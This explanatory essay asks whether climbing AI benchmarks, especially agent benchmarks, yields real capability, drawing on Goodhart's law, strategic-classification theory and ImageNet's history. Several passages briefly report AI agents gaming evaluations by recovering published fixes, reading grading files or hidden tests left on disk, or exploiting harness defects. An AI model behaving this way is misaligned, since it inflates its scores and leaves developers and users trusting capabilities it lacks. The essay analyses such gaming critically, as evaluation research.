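# Does climbing benchmarks make AI agents more capable, or only better at benchmarks?

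## What hill-climbing on a benchmark means, and what counts as gaming

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers also use benchmarks for hill-climbing, which means changing a system, measuring it again, and keeping the change if the score went up. Many of the newer benchmarks test agents, which are AI models that use tools (a command line, a browser, files) over many steps. Researchers disagree about what a rising score on these tests shows.

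Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, argues in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that shared tests are how the field learns what works. Researchers split their data into a training part and a test part, allow any method on the first, and compete for the highest rank on the second. Hardt grants nearly every criticism of this practice but points out that it has been the main way machine learning advances, with the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark as the standard example. If that progress is real, benchmarks in some sense worked. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the resulting norm that researchers justify a new method mostly by beating the best existing score. Doing without tests is not obviously better, since product teams that have none wait for users to complain and cannot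 tell a real decline from noise, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

Others hold that agents now raise their scores without gaining the skill being tested. Daniel Kang, in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, reports that a program that does nothing outscored one of OpenAI's reasoning models on TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents, because in some tasks the right outcome is to refuse the request and change nothing. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, describe agents that recover public solutions or read the grading files. Heiner (2026), writing for Surge AI, a company that makes its own benchmarks, describes in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* how a model is released with impressive charts, but the people who try it find that their experience has not improved. A Google DeepMind employee conceded part of this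 in a 2025 comment under *Are the AI labs just cheating?*, writing that the company does hill-climb on notable benchmarks and that some overfitting is likely, but denying that it intentionally trains on test data.

### One bug, one agent, one score

Suppose a small calendar library crashes when someone adds a year to 29 February. A benchmark maker can turn this bug into a task by giving an agent the user's bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed. The agent reads files, runs commands, reproduces the crash, edits a few lines and stops. A grading program then runs tests that the agent never saw. The tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and those that already passed must still pass, so the agent gets no credit for a fix that breaks something else. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, works this way, as Anthropic explains. The score is the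 percentage of bugs fixed.

The harness is everything around the model in this set-up, namely the prompts, tools, permissions and the program that scores the result. Anthropic splits the harness into an agent harness, which lets the model act, and an evaluation harness, which runs and grades the tasks. A score measures the model and the harness together, so changing either can change it.

A hundred repaired bugs matter mainly because they represent a wider range of bugs, most of which will never appear in a test. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, includes this idea in its definition of a benchmark as a combination of test data and metrics "conceptualised as representing one or more specific tasks or related capabilities". Capability, in this sense, is what the agent can do across that whole range.

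Suppose the agent fixes 40 of the hundred. Its developer reads the records of the failures and notices that the agent often stops without running the project's own tests. The developer adds an instruction to run them, changes nothing else, and repeats all hundred tasks. The score rises to 46, so the developer keeps the instruction. Next the developer tries a longer memory for earlier steps, which lowers the score to 45, and removes it. Hill-climbing consists of repeating this cycle, keeping the changes that raise the score and dropping the others. The explanatory page *karpathy/autoresearch* describes a project by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent carries out the cycle itself. The agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains for five minutes, checks one number, and keeps or reverts the edit, about a hundred times a night.

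Large developers hill-climb in the same way, with far more at stake. Nathan Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, says that labs hill-climb on about 50 prioritised tests and use benchmark scores to make decisions such as what mix of training data to use and which version of a model to ship. A developer who changes only the harness, without training the model, is still fitting a system to a test. Trivedy, in *Better Harness*, a post for the agent-software company LangChain, calls evaluations "training data for agents".

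Hill-climbing doesn't require anyone to know why the score went up. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers who see a composite score move by a few points and have no idea why. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that scored better on a test involving database queries. The model tended to limit how many rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When an Anthropic engineer fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared. A developer who kept every change that raised the score would have kept the new model and credited it with a skill.

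### Improvement and gaming

Teachers and employers had this problem long before AI developers did. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives the example of a teacher who sees only a student's test and homework marks. The student can raise both marks by studying, or raise one by cheating on the test and the other by copying homework from the web. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 units to each mark, and an hour of either form of cheating adds 3 units to one mark. Cheating is then the faster way to raise either mark alone, but matching an hour of studying on both marks takes 40 minutes of cheating on the test and 40 minutes of copying. The teacher can therefore weight the two marks so that studying is the best use of the student's time.

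If the yield of cheating rises to 5 units, the same replacement takes 2/5 + 2/5 of an hour, or 48 minutes. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in such a case no grading rule that rewards higher marks will get the student to study at all. Hill-climbing fits this model even when no one intends to game the benchmark. A developer who keeps whatever raises the score will, after enough rounds, drift towards whichever route to a high score takes the least effort.

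Kleinberg and Raghavan leave it to the evaluator to say which kinds of effort are worth having. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, supply a criterion. Their example is a software company that screens job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants notice and contribute more. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule has improved them. If skilled people merely tend to contribute, the applicants have changed their screening result and nothing else. Improvement, then, is a response to a measurement that causes a rise in the quality being measured; gaming changes only the measurement. With Y for the quality and f for the rule, they define

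I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

and say that f incentivises improvement if I(f) is above zero, and gaming otherwise. For an agent, Y is its capability, and the benchmark score is the measurement.

This definition doesn't depend on intent, so an honest developer can game a benchmark by accident. Nobody can distinguish gaming from improvement by the score alone, because it rises in both cases. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that incentivise improvement is as hard as discovering the causal structure behind the measurements.

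They also show, more surprisingly, that a measurement with no causal influence on the quality can still lead to improvement, if the easiest way to change the measurement is to change something that does affect the quality. For example, passing hidden tests does not make an agent good at debugging, but if becoming good at debugging is the easiest way to pass them, climbing will produce better debugging. Much of the dispute over agents is about whether improving the skill being tested is usually the easiest way to raise the score. People who trust benchmarks are betting that it is, while critics have found cases where other ways are easier.

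### Four parts of a rise

Actual score gains have mixed sources. Suppose a year of climbing raises the bug-fixing agent's score from 40% to 60%. Some of those 20 points may come from skill that transfers, meaning it also helps on tasks the developers didn't train or select on. For instance, the agent may have learned to reproduce a crash before editing anything, which is useful in any codebase.

Some of the improvement may be specific to the test. If the hundred bugs come from a handful of projects, the agent may have learned those projects' layout, their testing tools and the usual size of a fix.

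The agent may also have obtained answers or scores in ways the task's designers did not intend, such as finding the published repair online or reading hidden tests that someone had left on the disk. Shao and colleagues measure the effect of a shortcut as the score with it minus the score on the same task without it. They count shortcuts even when the agent broke no rule. Searching the web or reading a file can be allowed and still spoil the measurement, because a score supports a claim about a capability only if success requires that capability. But an exposed answer file does not invalidate a run in which the agent never used it.

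The rest is luck, which looks like progress when a developer keeps whichever change scores best. The same model gets different scores on different runs. Lambert reports that the standard deviation between runs is 0.25 to 1.5 points on most reasoning benchmarks, and suspects that it could be higher for agents. Suppose it is 1.5 points, and a developer tries twenty changes that have no effect. If the noise follows a bell curve, the best of the twenty scores will on average be about 2.8 points above the model's true level, and the developer will keep that change.

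Test-specific skill is hard to classify. The agent does fix those bugs, nobody broke a rule, and a programmer who maintains one of those projects now has a better tool, so "cheating" is the wrong word. But people who quote the score usually mean software repair in general, and familiarity with a few projects improves that much less than it improves the score. Under the causal definition, this familiarity counts as improvement if Y is repair work in these projects, but mostly as gaming if Y is repair work anywhere. An OpenAI employee who works on evaluation made a similar distinction in the comments on *Are the AI labs just cheating?*, telling a user who had called recent progress "bullshit" that "narrow" was the word he wanted.

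Schools have the same grey area. Daniel Koretz, an education researcher whom Kleinberg and Raghavan quote, distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation. Advocates of high-stakes tests want teachers to work more effectively, teach more and work harder. Reallocation, alignment and coaching fall between these three and cheating, which nobody wants. In them, a teacher spends more time on the material the test covers or on the form of its questions. In *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (2005), Koretz argues that matching a test to the curriculum does not prevent inflated scores. Pupils can learn worthwhile material and still get marks that overstate their knowledge of the subject.

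### Retained gain

Retained gain is the rise on a stricter or newer measure divided by the rise on the original score. It expresses how much of the original rise remains under the new measure. Calculating it requires an older and a newer system, each scored on both tests. The figures in this table are invented.

| Test | Older agent | Newer agent | Rise | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 40% | 60% | 20 points | – |
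| Test A: fresh, harder bugs | 25% | 37% | 12 points | 12/20 = 0.6 |
| Test B: fresh, easier bugs | 55% | 58% | 3 points | 3/20 = 0.15 |

On test A, the newer agent drops from 60% to 37%, and the older agent drops from 40% to 25%. Harder bugs alone could cause both drops, so the lower scores don't show whether there was gaming. The newer agent's lead shrinks from 20 points to 12, so more than half of the year's gain remains. On test B, the newer agent scores 58%, almost its old score, but the older agent does nearly as well, so hardly any of the gain remains.

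A smaller rise is evidence, but not proof. If each score has 1.5 points of noise, the difference between two scores has about 2, so the true rise on test B could easily be 1 or 5 points instead of 3. Scores near 0% or 100% can also hide a difference. The fresh bugs may also require skills that the original benchmark never covered, in which case the gain was real but the second test didn't measure it.

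Which part of a gain disappears also depends on the second test. Rerunning the agent on the same bugs with web access off removes the answers it looked up and some of the luck. Using fresh bugs from the same projects also removes memorised answers, but test-specific skill remains and shows up only when the agent is tested on unfamiliar projects. A retained gain of 0.6 therefore means little unless we know what the second test changed.

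Education researchers have made this comparison for decades. Koretz told Education Week in 2008 that "improving performance on the familiar but not the unfamiliar is score inflation." Brookings' *The costs of misusing test based accountability in schools* lists larger gains on high-stakes tests than on low-stakes ones (a retained gain below 1) among the documented harms.

### Goodhart's law

People usually call all of this Goodhart's law, though the term is too broad. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) traces the better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, to Strathern in 1997. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim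 and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, each of which has a counterpart in hill-climbing.

In the regressional variant, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, as happened with the twenty useless changes. No choice of measure avoids this entirely. In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds among ordinary cases fails among extreme ones. For example, bug-fixing scores may track general programming skill well among agents that weren't tuned for the test, but badly among agents that were heavily tuned for it.

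The causal variant covers actions that break the link between measure and goal. A teacher who alters grades does this, and an agent that reads the hidden tests does much the same. In another of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a teacher trains pupils in test-taking, and scores on two tests that used to agree will probably agree less afterwards. Test-specific skill has a similar effect on a pair of benchmarks. In the adversarial variant, someone with other goals responds to the measure, as when people in colonial India supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A company whose sales depend on a leaderboard has a similar incentive.

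The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and that its "regressional" variant does not feel like what the original law was about. The second objection, about noise, seems fair for benchmarks. Selecting on a noisy score makes the winner look better than it is, but on average the winner is no worse than the systems it beat, and the link between score and ability has not collapsed.

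The popular wording of Goodhart's law doesn't specify how bad the damage gets. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how likely very large discrepancies are. If the second test tracks the goal well, a retained gain near zero fits the weak law and a negative one fits the strong law. Test A, with a retained gain of 0.6, fits neither, because its benchmark led the developers to a better agent even though it overstated the year's progress.

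## How ImageNet drove progress in computer vision

ImageNet is the usual example of benchmark climbing that worked. Between 2010 and 2017, entrants in its yearly contest cut the error rate for naming the object in a photograph from 28.2% to 2.25%, and their methods spread through the rest of computer vision. But the contest differed from today's agent benchmarks in several ways, and some of the later gains did not carry over to practical tasks.

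### The common task method

The format is older than ImageNet. In the 1960s John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, reviewed American research on machine translation and concluded that attractive theories had distracted researchers from how well their programs translated. Funding then nearly disappeared for decades.

In the 1980s DARPA, the US defence research agency, answered Pierce's complaint by adopting what is now called the common task method. A referee keeps the test data from the competitors and scores their programs on it. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Raji, Bender and colleagues, tells the method's history, drawing on the linguist Mark Liberman and the statistician David Donoho, and names Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA as its main promoters. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* describes an early round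 for speech recognition, which used both recorded speech and "live talkers".

Funders could now see whether their money was buying lower error rates. Researchers who used to get results about twice a year could test an idea every hour. The whole field was hill-climbing, and Liberman says error rates fell by a fixed percentage each year until they levelled off, mostly through many small improvements.

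Koch and Peterson (2024) argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that the US government imposed this system on AI research after the field had failed to make progress on its own terms. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* points out that DARPA had the authority and the money to do it.

The method reached computer vision in 1993 with FERET, a government programme for testing face recognition. Before FERET, only a few face-recognition algorithms had reported results on a common set of pictures. In 2005 a yearly contest called PASCAL VOC began using common sets of pictures to test recognition of everyday objects, eventually covering 20 kinds. The ImageNet organisers adopted much of its design on a larger scale.

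### How the contest worked

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. By 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), a paper by the contest's organisers. The categories came from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. The organisers collected candidate pictures from search engines and paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to confirm what each one showed, with several people voting on each image. When the organisers rechecked 1,500 of the contest's test images, they found five wrong labels.

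The contest used 1,000 of these categories. Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled images for training and another 50,000 for checking their own work. For the test, the organisers gathered new photographs, 150,000 in the first year and 100,000 after that, and released them without labels. Entrants sent their programs' answers to a server and learned the results when the competition closed.

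Each test image had only one correct label, although a photograph often shows several things. If the label is "bicycle" and there is also a dog in the picture, a program that answers "dog" has not really made a mistake. The organisers therefore let each program name five categories per image:

top-5 error = (images whose label is missing from the five guesses) / (all test images)

The organisers also tried counting only the first guess, and giving smaller penalties for near misses, such as confusing two breeds of dog. All three measures ranked the entrants the same way, so they kept the simplest.

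Russakovsky and colleagues give these results for teams that used only the supplied training data:

| Year | Winner | Winner's error | Runner-up's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 7.3% |

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives later error rates of 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, the classification contest's last year. It puts a trained person's error rate at about 5%.

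The best-remembered result came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the program now known as AlexNet and won by 9.8 percentage points. With 100,000 test images, the 99.9% confidence interval around each score was about half a point either way, so chance could not explain the gap. The rest of the field seems to have stalled, because all five other teams did worse than the previous year's winner. But the organisers had replaced 90 categories with dog breeds for the 2012 test, which may have made it harder.

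### What the contest contributed

The contest gave researchers a common target that was much harder than what they had before. Earlier collections had thousands of images and dozens of categories, according to *Academic competitions* (2023), a survey of scientific contests. Groups in Toronto, Tokyo and Amsterdam now trained on the same pictures, and anyone could compare their error rates.

The organisers withheld the test labels, so a team could not fit its program to the answers. Comparing programs was also easy, because nobody had to rerun a rival's program or follow an argument about why it ought to work. Koch and Peterson contrast this "formal" evaluation with the "organic" kind found in most sciences, where researchers read, cite, copy or ignore each other's work for years and weigh accuracy against qualities such as simplicity and explanatory value. Organic evaluation considers more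 criteria, but it is slow and makes it easy for established researchers to ignore a method they dislike.

This mattered for AlexNet because its method was out of favour. AlexNet is a convolutional neural network, which passes an image through many layers of small filters and learns from examples what the filters should detect. The winners of 2010 and 2011 had trained classifiers on features designed by people, such as descriptions of the edges around a point. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept it without benchmarks like ImageNet.

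*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) notes that Hinton and two other neural network pioneers later called AlexNet the catalyst of the deep learning revolution. Hinton was on the winning team, so this is not a neutral judgement. The entry lists are better evidence of AlexNet's influence. In 2013, 24 teams took part, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. By 2014 almost all teams did, so the field had changed its main method within about two years of AlexNet's win.

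### What data and processors contributed

The benchmark was only one cause of this progress. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, and its makers needed a very large collection of labelled images to set them. They also needed graphics processors, chips that can do many simple calculations at once. The network's basic idea came from earlier research. Koch and Peterson go further and say that deep learning took over "not because of any major intellectual advancement" but because it benefited more than other methods from large datasets and faster computing. *Academic competitions* takes a more moderate view, saying that the contest did not provoke the new inventions but was their "catalyst and solid test bed".

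ImageNet was also both a test and a source of training data. If the organisers had published only the 100,000 test images, the contest could still have ranked programs, but nobody could have trained AlexNet on them. Some of the progress that people credit to benchmarking therefore came from the 1.2 million labelled training photographs. An agent benchmark of a few hundred tasks can measure agents but gives them very little to learn from.

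Russakovsky and colleagues tried to separate the effect of data from that of better methods in another part of the contest, object detection. Programs had to find every object from 200 categories and draw a box around it, and were scored from 0 to 100. The winning score rose from 22.6 in 2013 to 43.9 in 2014, but the 2014 entrants also had more training data. The University of Amsterdam's 2013 program scored 22.6 with the old data and 26.3 with the new, so the extra data added 3.7 points. The team's improved program scored 32.0 with the new data, a further gain of 5.7 points. In several such comparisons, extra data added between 1 and 4 points, which suggests that most of the one-year rise came from better methods.

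This comparison only covers the step from a large dataset to a somewhat larger one. It doesn't show how far the same researchers would have got without ImageNet's images, or without graphics processors. Given the data and the chips, someone would probably have shown the strength of deep networks eventually. The contest made the result hard to dismiss and easy to act on, so its main effect as a measurement was to make the field change direction faster.

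### Did the gains carry over to other tasks?

A lower error rate on one contest would not mean much if the new networks were only good at that contest. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested whether networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on 12 other image collections, including food, birds, cars, aircraft, textures and scenes. They compared 16 networks, whose first guesses were right for between 71.6% and 80.8% of ImageNet images.

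They tried three ways of reusing a network. In the first, they froze the trained network and fitted a simple classifier to its internal description of each image. Average accuracy on the 12 collections then rose with ImageNet accuracy, with a correlation of 0.99. In the second, they continued to train the whole network on the new images, and the correlation was 0.96. In the third, they kept only the network's design, or architecture, and trained it from scratch. The correlation fell to 0.55 overall, but was 0.86 on the larger collections. Because these networks had not been trained on ImageNet, the remaining correlation suggests that the designs had improved.

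They concluded that the field had largely not overfitted to ImageNet. A better ImageNet network, trained further, beat every specialised transfer method they compared it with. Earlier work on object detection had also found that better ImageNet classifiers made better detectors, although other choices in the detector's design mattered more.

A correlation of 0.99 means that networks that did better on ImageNet also tended to do better on the other datasets, but it doesn't show how much of the gain carried over. The correlation could be just as high if the gains on the other datasets were much smaller. It also depended on Kornblith and colleagues retraining all the networks with the same settings. When they used the versions that developers had published, the correlation for frozen networks was low and not statistically significant.

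The cause was a handful of training tricks that some developers had adopted, such as slightly blurring the correct answers during training. The tricks changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but they lowered the frozen networks' performance on other images by about as much as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks. A developer who looked only at the ImageNet score would have kept the tricks and never noticed the damage. Further training on those other images greatly reduced it.

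Five years later, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) found much weaker transfer in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* They chose six datasets that specialists had assembled for practical purposes, and carefully tuned 19 networks, from AlexNet to recent designs, on each one. They then fitted a line to the results of the networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet. The slope of this line is a retained gain.

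| Practical task | Rise per ImageNet point |
|---|---|
| Classifying proteins in microscope images | 0.29 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.05 |
| Diagnosing disease in cassava leaves | 0.02 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.01 |
| Classifying satellite images | 0.00 |

Each slope is a rough estimate, because the points scatter widely around the lines and the tasks use different scoring rules. Still, nearly a decade of better architectures brought little or no improvement on four of the six tasks.

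Fang and colleagues checked whether their result arose because the practical tasks were already so easy that no network could do better. They compared their networks with the winners of public competitions on the same data. On eye disease, the best competition entry scored 0.936, where 1 means perfect agreement with doctors. They raised the score of an older network, ResNet-50, to 0.896 by using larger images, extra training data and more varied copies of the pictures. A deeper network of the same family reached only 0.890 with similar help. So there was room to improve, but the improvement came from work on the task itself rather than from a better ImageNet architecture.

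The two studies probably disagree because they used different kinds of pictures. The age of the networks can't explain the disagreement, since the studies overlap in the networks they cover. Fang and colleagues found that all 12 collections in the earlier study came from the web, like ImageNet. Networks that get better at ImageNet seem to get better at web photographs of objects, but much less reliably at medical scans or satellite images. The camera-trap result is a partial exception, perhaps because ImageNet contains many animals.

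Early gains on ImageNet seem to have carried over to other tasks more than later gains did. Fang and colleagues accept that many other vision tasks benefited from the 2012 discovery that large convolutional networks trained on graphics processors work well. Across all the networks they tested, starting with AlexNet, performance on other tasks clearly tended to rise with ImageNet accuracy, and the trend became weak only among networks above 70%. Recht and others built a new test set to study a separate question, which is how well networks do on new photographs of the same 1,000 categories. A network's gains can hold up on those photographs without making it any better at diagnosing eye disease.

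### Baidu's extra submissions

ImageNet also had a cheating scandal. Between contests, the organisers kept the test server open so researchers could test new programs against the hidden labels, but they allowed each team only two submissions a week. In May 2015 the Chinese company Baidu reported an error of 4.58%, below Google's 4.82%. In June the organisers announced that Baidu's team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in about six months, including 40 in five days. They asked the team not to take part for a year. Baidu apologised and dismissed the team's leader.

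Baidu's team did not have the answers, but the extra submissions gave it many more chances of a lucky score, as with the twenty useless changes. By a rough calculation, chance alone moves a score by about 0.07 points at an error rate of 5% on 100,000 images. If 200 equally good and unrelated programs were tested, the best would on average look about 0.19 points better than it was. Versions of one program make mostly the same mistakes, so Baidu's advantage was probably smaller.

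Even so, 0.19 points is close to the 0.24 points that separated Baidu from Google. Gaming on this scale could decide first place, but it could not have produced a fall of 26 points over seven years. The organisers caught it because every attempt went through a server they controlled.

### The critics, and the case for benchmarks

Koch and Peterson mainly object that the field stopped pursuing alternatives to deep learning. They call the result a monoculture, by analogy with a farm that plants a single very productive crop. Eriksson and colleagues summarise the evidence that several rival approaches, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after about 2014. Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks that reward accuracy and little else, since deep networks can reliably gain accuracy by growing larger. If a researcher needs a record score to publish well, "the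 safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

This can be true even though a benchmark overturned the accepted method in 2012, because AlexNet won on its first attempt. A contest is a good way to identify an outsider's method that already works better, but it offers nothing to a method that would need five years of poor scores before overtaking the leader. The leaderboard doesn't show how many such methods there were. The rival approaches may also have faded because they were worse, so their disappearance alone doesn't show that the field lost anything.

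Raji and colleagues object to what people claim based on ImageNet scores. Their title comes from a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. ImageNet's creators described it in similarly broad terms, and others cited rising scores as progress towards general-purpose AI. But the dataset's contents reflect particular choices. The contest had 120 categories for dog breeds, while Kornblith and colleagues counted only ten broad types of car. The common task method began with narrow jobs like transcribing speech, where the test closely resembled the intended use. Raji and colleagues think this resemblance is lost when the method is used to measure "visual understanding" in general. The near-zero slopes that Fang and colleagues later found are good evidence for their view.

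More recent critics also question the rankings themselves. *Position* (2026) argues that machine learning should value ideas over leaderboard gains. It cites work showing that the winner often depends on which test set researchers choose, and that random variation in training can be larger than the reported improvement.

Despite these criticisms, Raji and colleagues explicitly accept that benchmarks have value. Koch and Peterson provide one of the strongest arguments for them, concluding that AI's most dramatic progress came after, and largely because, the field gave up its freedom to judge its own work. David Patterson, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, argued in 2012 that with good benchmarks "we settle debates and the field makes rapid progress", while with bad ones "progress can be problematic" (quoted by Zhu in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*).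 ImageNet supports his claim about good benchmarks, at least for its early years.

### What agent benchmarks would need to share

Anyone who cites ImageNet as a reason to trust rising agent scores assumes that agent benchmarks share its strengths. For the comparison to hold, those benchmarks would need most of the following features.

- Passing has to require the skill. Zhu calls this task validity. An ImageNet program received a picture and returned labels, which left it few other ways to succeed, whereas an agent can search the web, read stray files or sometimes pass by doing nothing.
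- The grading has to be right, which Zhu calls outcome validity. ImageNet's organisers found five bad labels in 1,500. Zhu reports implementation flaws in more than half of the agent benchmarks that the team assessed.
- Someone other than the competitors has to hold the answers, run the scoring and count the attempts. Without this, nobody would have noticed Baidu's 200 submissions.
- There have to be enough tasks. If an agent solves about half of a hundred tasks, its score has a standard error of 5 points, so a lead of a few points means very little.
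- Competitors should work under the same conditions, or at least disclose the differences. ImageNet's entrants had the same training images, and when the organisers allowed outside data in 2014 they ranked those entries separately. If two agents differ in their training data, their harness and their computing budget, a higher score doesn't reveal which of these helped.
- Winners have to explain their methods. The organisers invited entrants to present their work at a workshop after each contest, and rivals could build on AlexNet within a year because they knew how it worked.
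- Researchers have to keep checking the gains on tasks that people actually need done. ImageNet's early gains carried over widely, and on several practical tasks the later ones did not, even though the ImageNet scores went on rising throughout.

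## Why reusing the ImageNet test set did little harm

Most ImageNet research didn't use the server that exposed Baidu, which hid its labels and counted submissions. Researchers usually scored their networks on the 50,000 labelled images that the organisers had published for practice, which anyone could use as often as they liked. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) points out that the official example code for PyTorch, a popular software library, scores a network on these images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version.

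For about ten years, researchers chose thousands of networks by their scores on the same 50,000 photographs. This should have favoured networks that happened to suit those photographs. In his article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt writes that machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet, although statisticians advise locking them in a vault. He says benchmarks worked even though they shouldn't have.

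### How wrong the scores could have been

A score on n images estimates a network's accuracy on all images of that kind. If nobody chose the network by its score, the chance that the estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With k such networks, the chance that at least one estimate is off by that much is at most k times larger. Setting 2k·e^(−2nε²) equal to 5% and solving for ε gives

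ε = √( ln(2k/0.05) / (2n) )

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) state the general form of this result in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. With 50,000 test images, we can be 95% confident that measured accuracy is within 0.6 percentage points of true accuracy for one network, within 1.0 for all of a thousand networks, and within 1.3 for all of a million. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of networks.

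The formula holds only if researchers choose all the networks before seeing any scores, but they design each new network in response to the last score. For questions with two possible answers, the worst possible error then grows like √(k/n), according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019). The table compares the two formulas for 1,000 models, leaving out a constant factor in the second.

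| Test | Models fixed in advance | Models chosen in response to scores, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 50,000 images | 1 point | 14 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | 10 points | no guarantee |

In the last cell the formula gives 141 points, which is more than any score can be wrong by.

For example, suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions, and a developer who knows none of the answers submits 1,000 sheets of random guesses. Each sheet scores close to 50%. The developer keeps the sheets that scored above 50%, reverses every answer on those that scored below, and takes the most common answer to each question across all the sheets. Each sheet is now slightly better than chance on this test, and combining the sheets adds up these slight advantages. By a rough calculation, the combined answers would score about 87% on this test but still 50% on new questions. If the test had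 50,000 questions, the same method would score only about 54% on it.

Ordinary researchers don't do this, and random guessing can't repair software. But an error of 14 points would have accounted for more than half of the 26-point gap between AlexNet and the best network of 2018, so we can't conclude from the size of the test set alone that the progress on ImageNet was real.

### New photographs for old networks

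In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) ran a direct check by testing old networks on new pictures. To gather the pictures, they repeated the original steps as closely as they could. They collected photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that the ImageNet organisers had also used, and took only those uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They then showed Mechanical Turk workers grids of 48 pictures and asked them to select the ones that showed a particular object, such as a goldfish.

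At least ten workers judged each picture. Recht and colleagues call the share who selected it the picture's selection frequency, and use it as a rough measure of how easy the picture is to recognise. They mixed some of the old test images into the grids so they could choose new pictures with the same spread of selection frequencies as the old ones. The finished set had ten pictures for each of the 1,000 categories.

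They ran more than 60 existing models on the new pictures, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. These are some of the results, counting only the first guess:

| Network | Old images | New images | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 points |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |

The ranking hardly changed, and the better networks lost slightly less accuracy than the others. Between AlexNet and PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones, so the retained gain was 1.07. A line fitted to all the models has a slope of 1.11 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.19), which means that each point gained on the old images brought, on average, at least a point on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the slope was 1.69.

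Later networks' lead over earlier ones did not shrink on new images. This is strong evidence that the lead did not come from reusing the test set. Later networks had been through more rounds of selection on the old images, so if that selection had produced their lead, the lead would have shrunk on new ones.

A retained gain above 1 can result from measuring progress in percentage points, even if researchers gained no more than they thought. In a simple model from Recht and colleagues, each network has a skill s and each image a difficulty t, and the network gets the image right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Harder images then reduce every network's effective skill by about the same amount. But the same reduction lowers accuracy more for a network near 50% than for one near 80%, because Φ is steepest at 50%. Converting the accuracies of AlexNet and PNASNet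 to this skill scale gives a retained gain of about 0.94, so nearly all of the progress remained on this scale too.

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and others found similar straight lines for many other pairs of test sets. The exceptions included tissue images from a new hospital. Hardt describes a more extreme case, in which researchers made ImageNot, a collection of noisy web data, as unlike ImageNet as they could. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that a benchmark's rankings, rather than its accuracy figures, can carry over to other settings.

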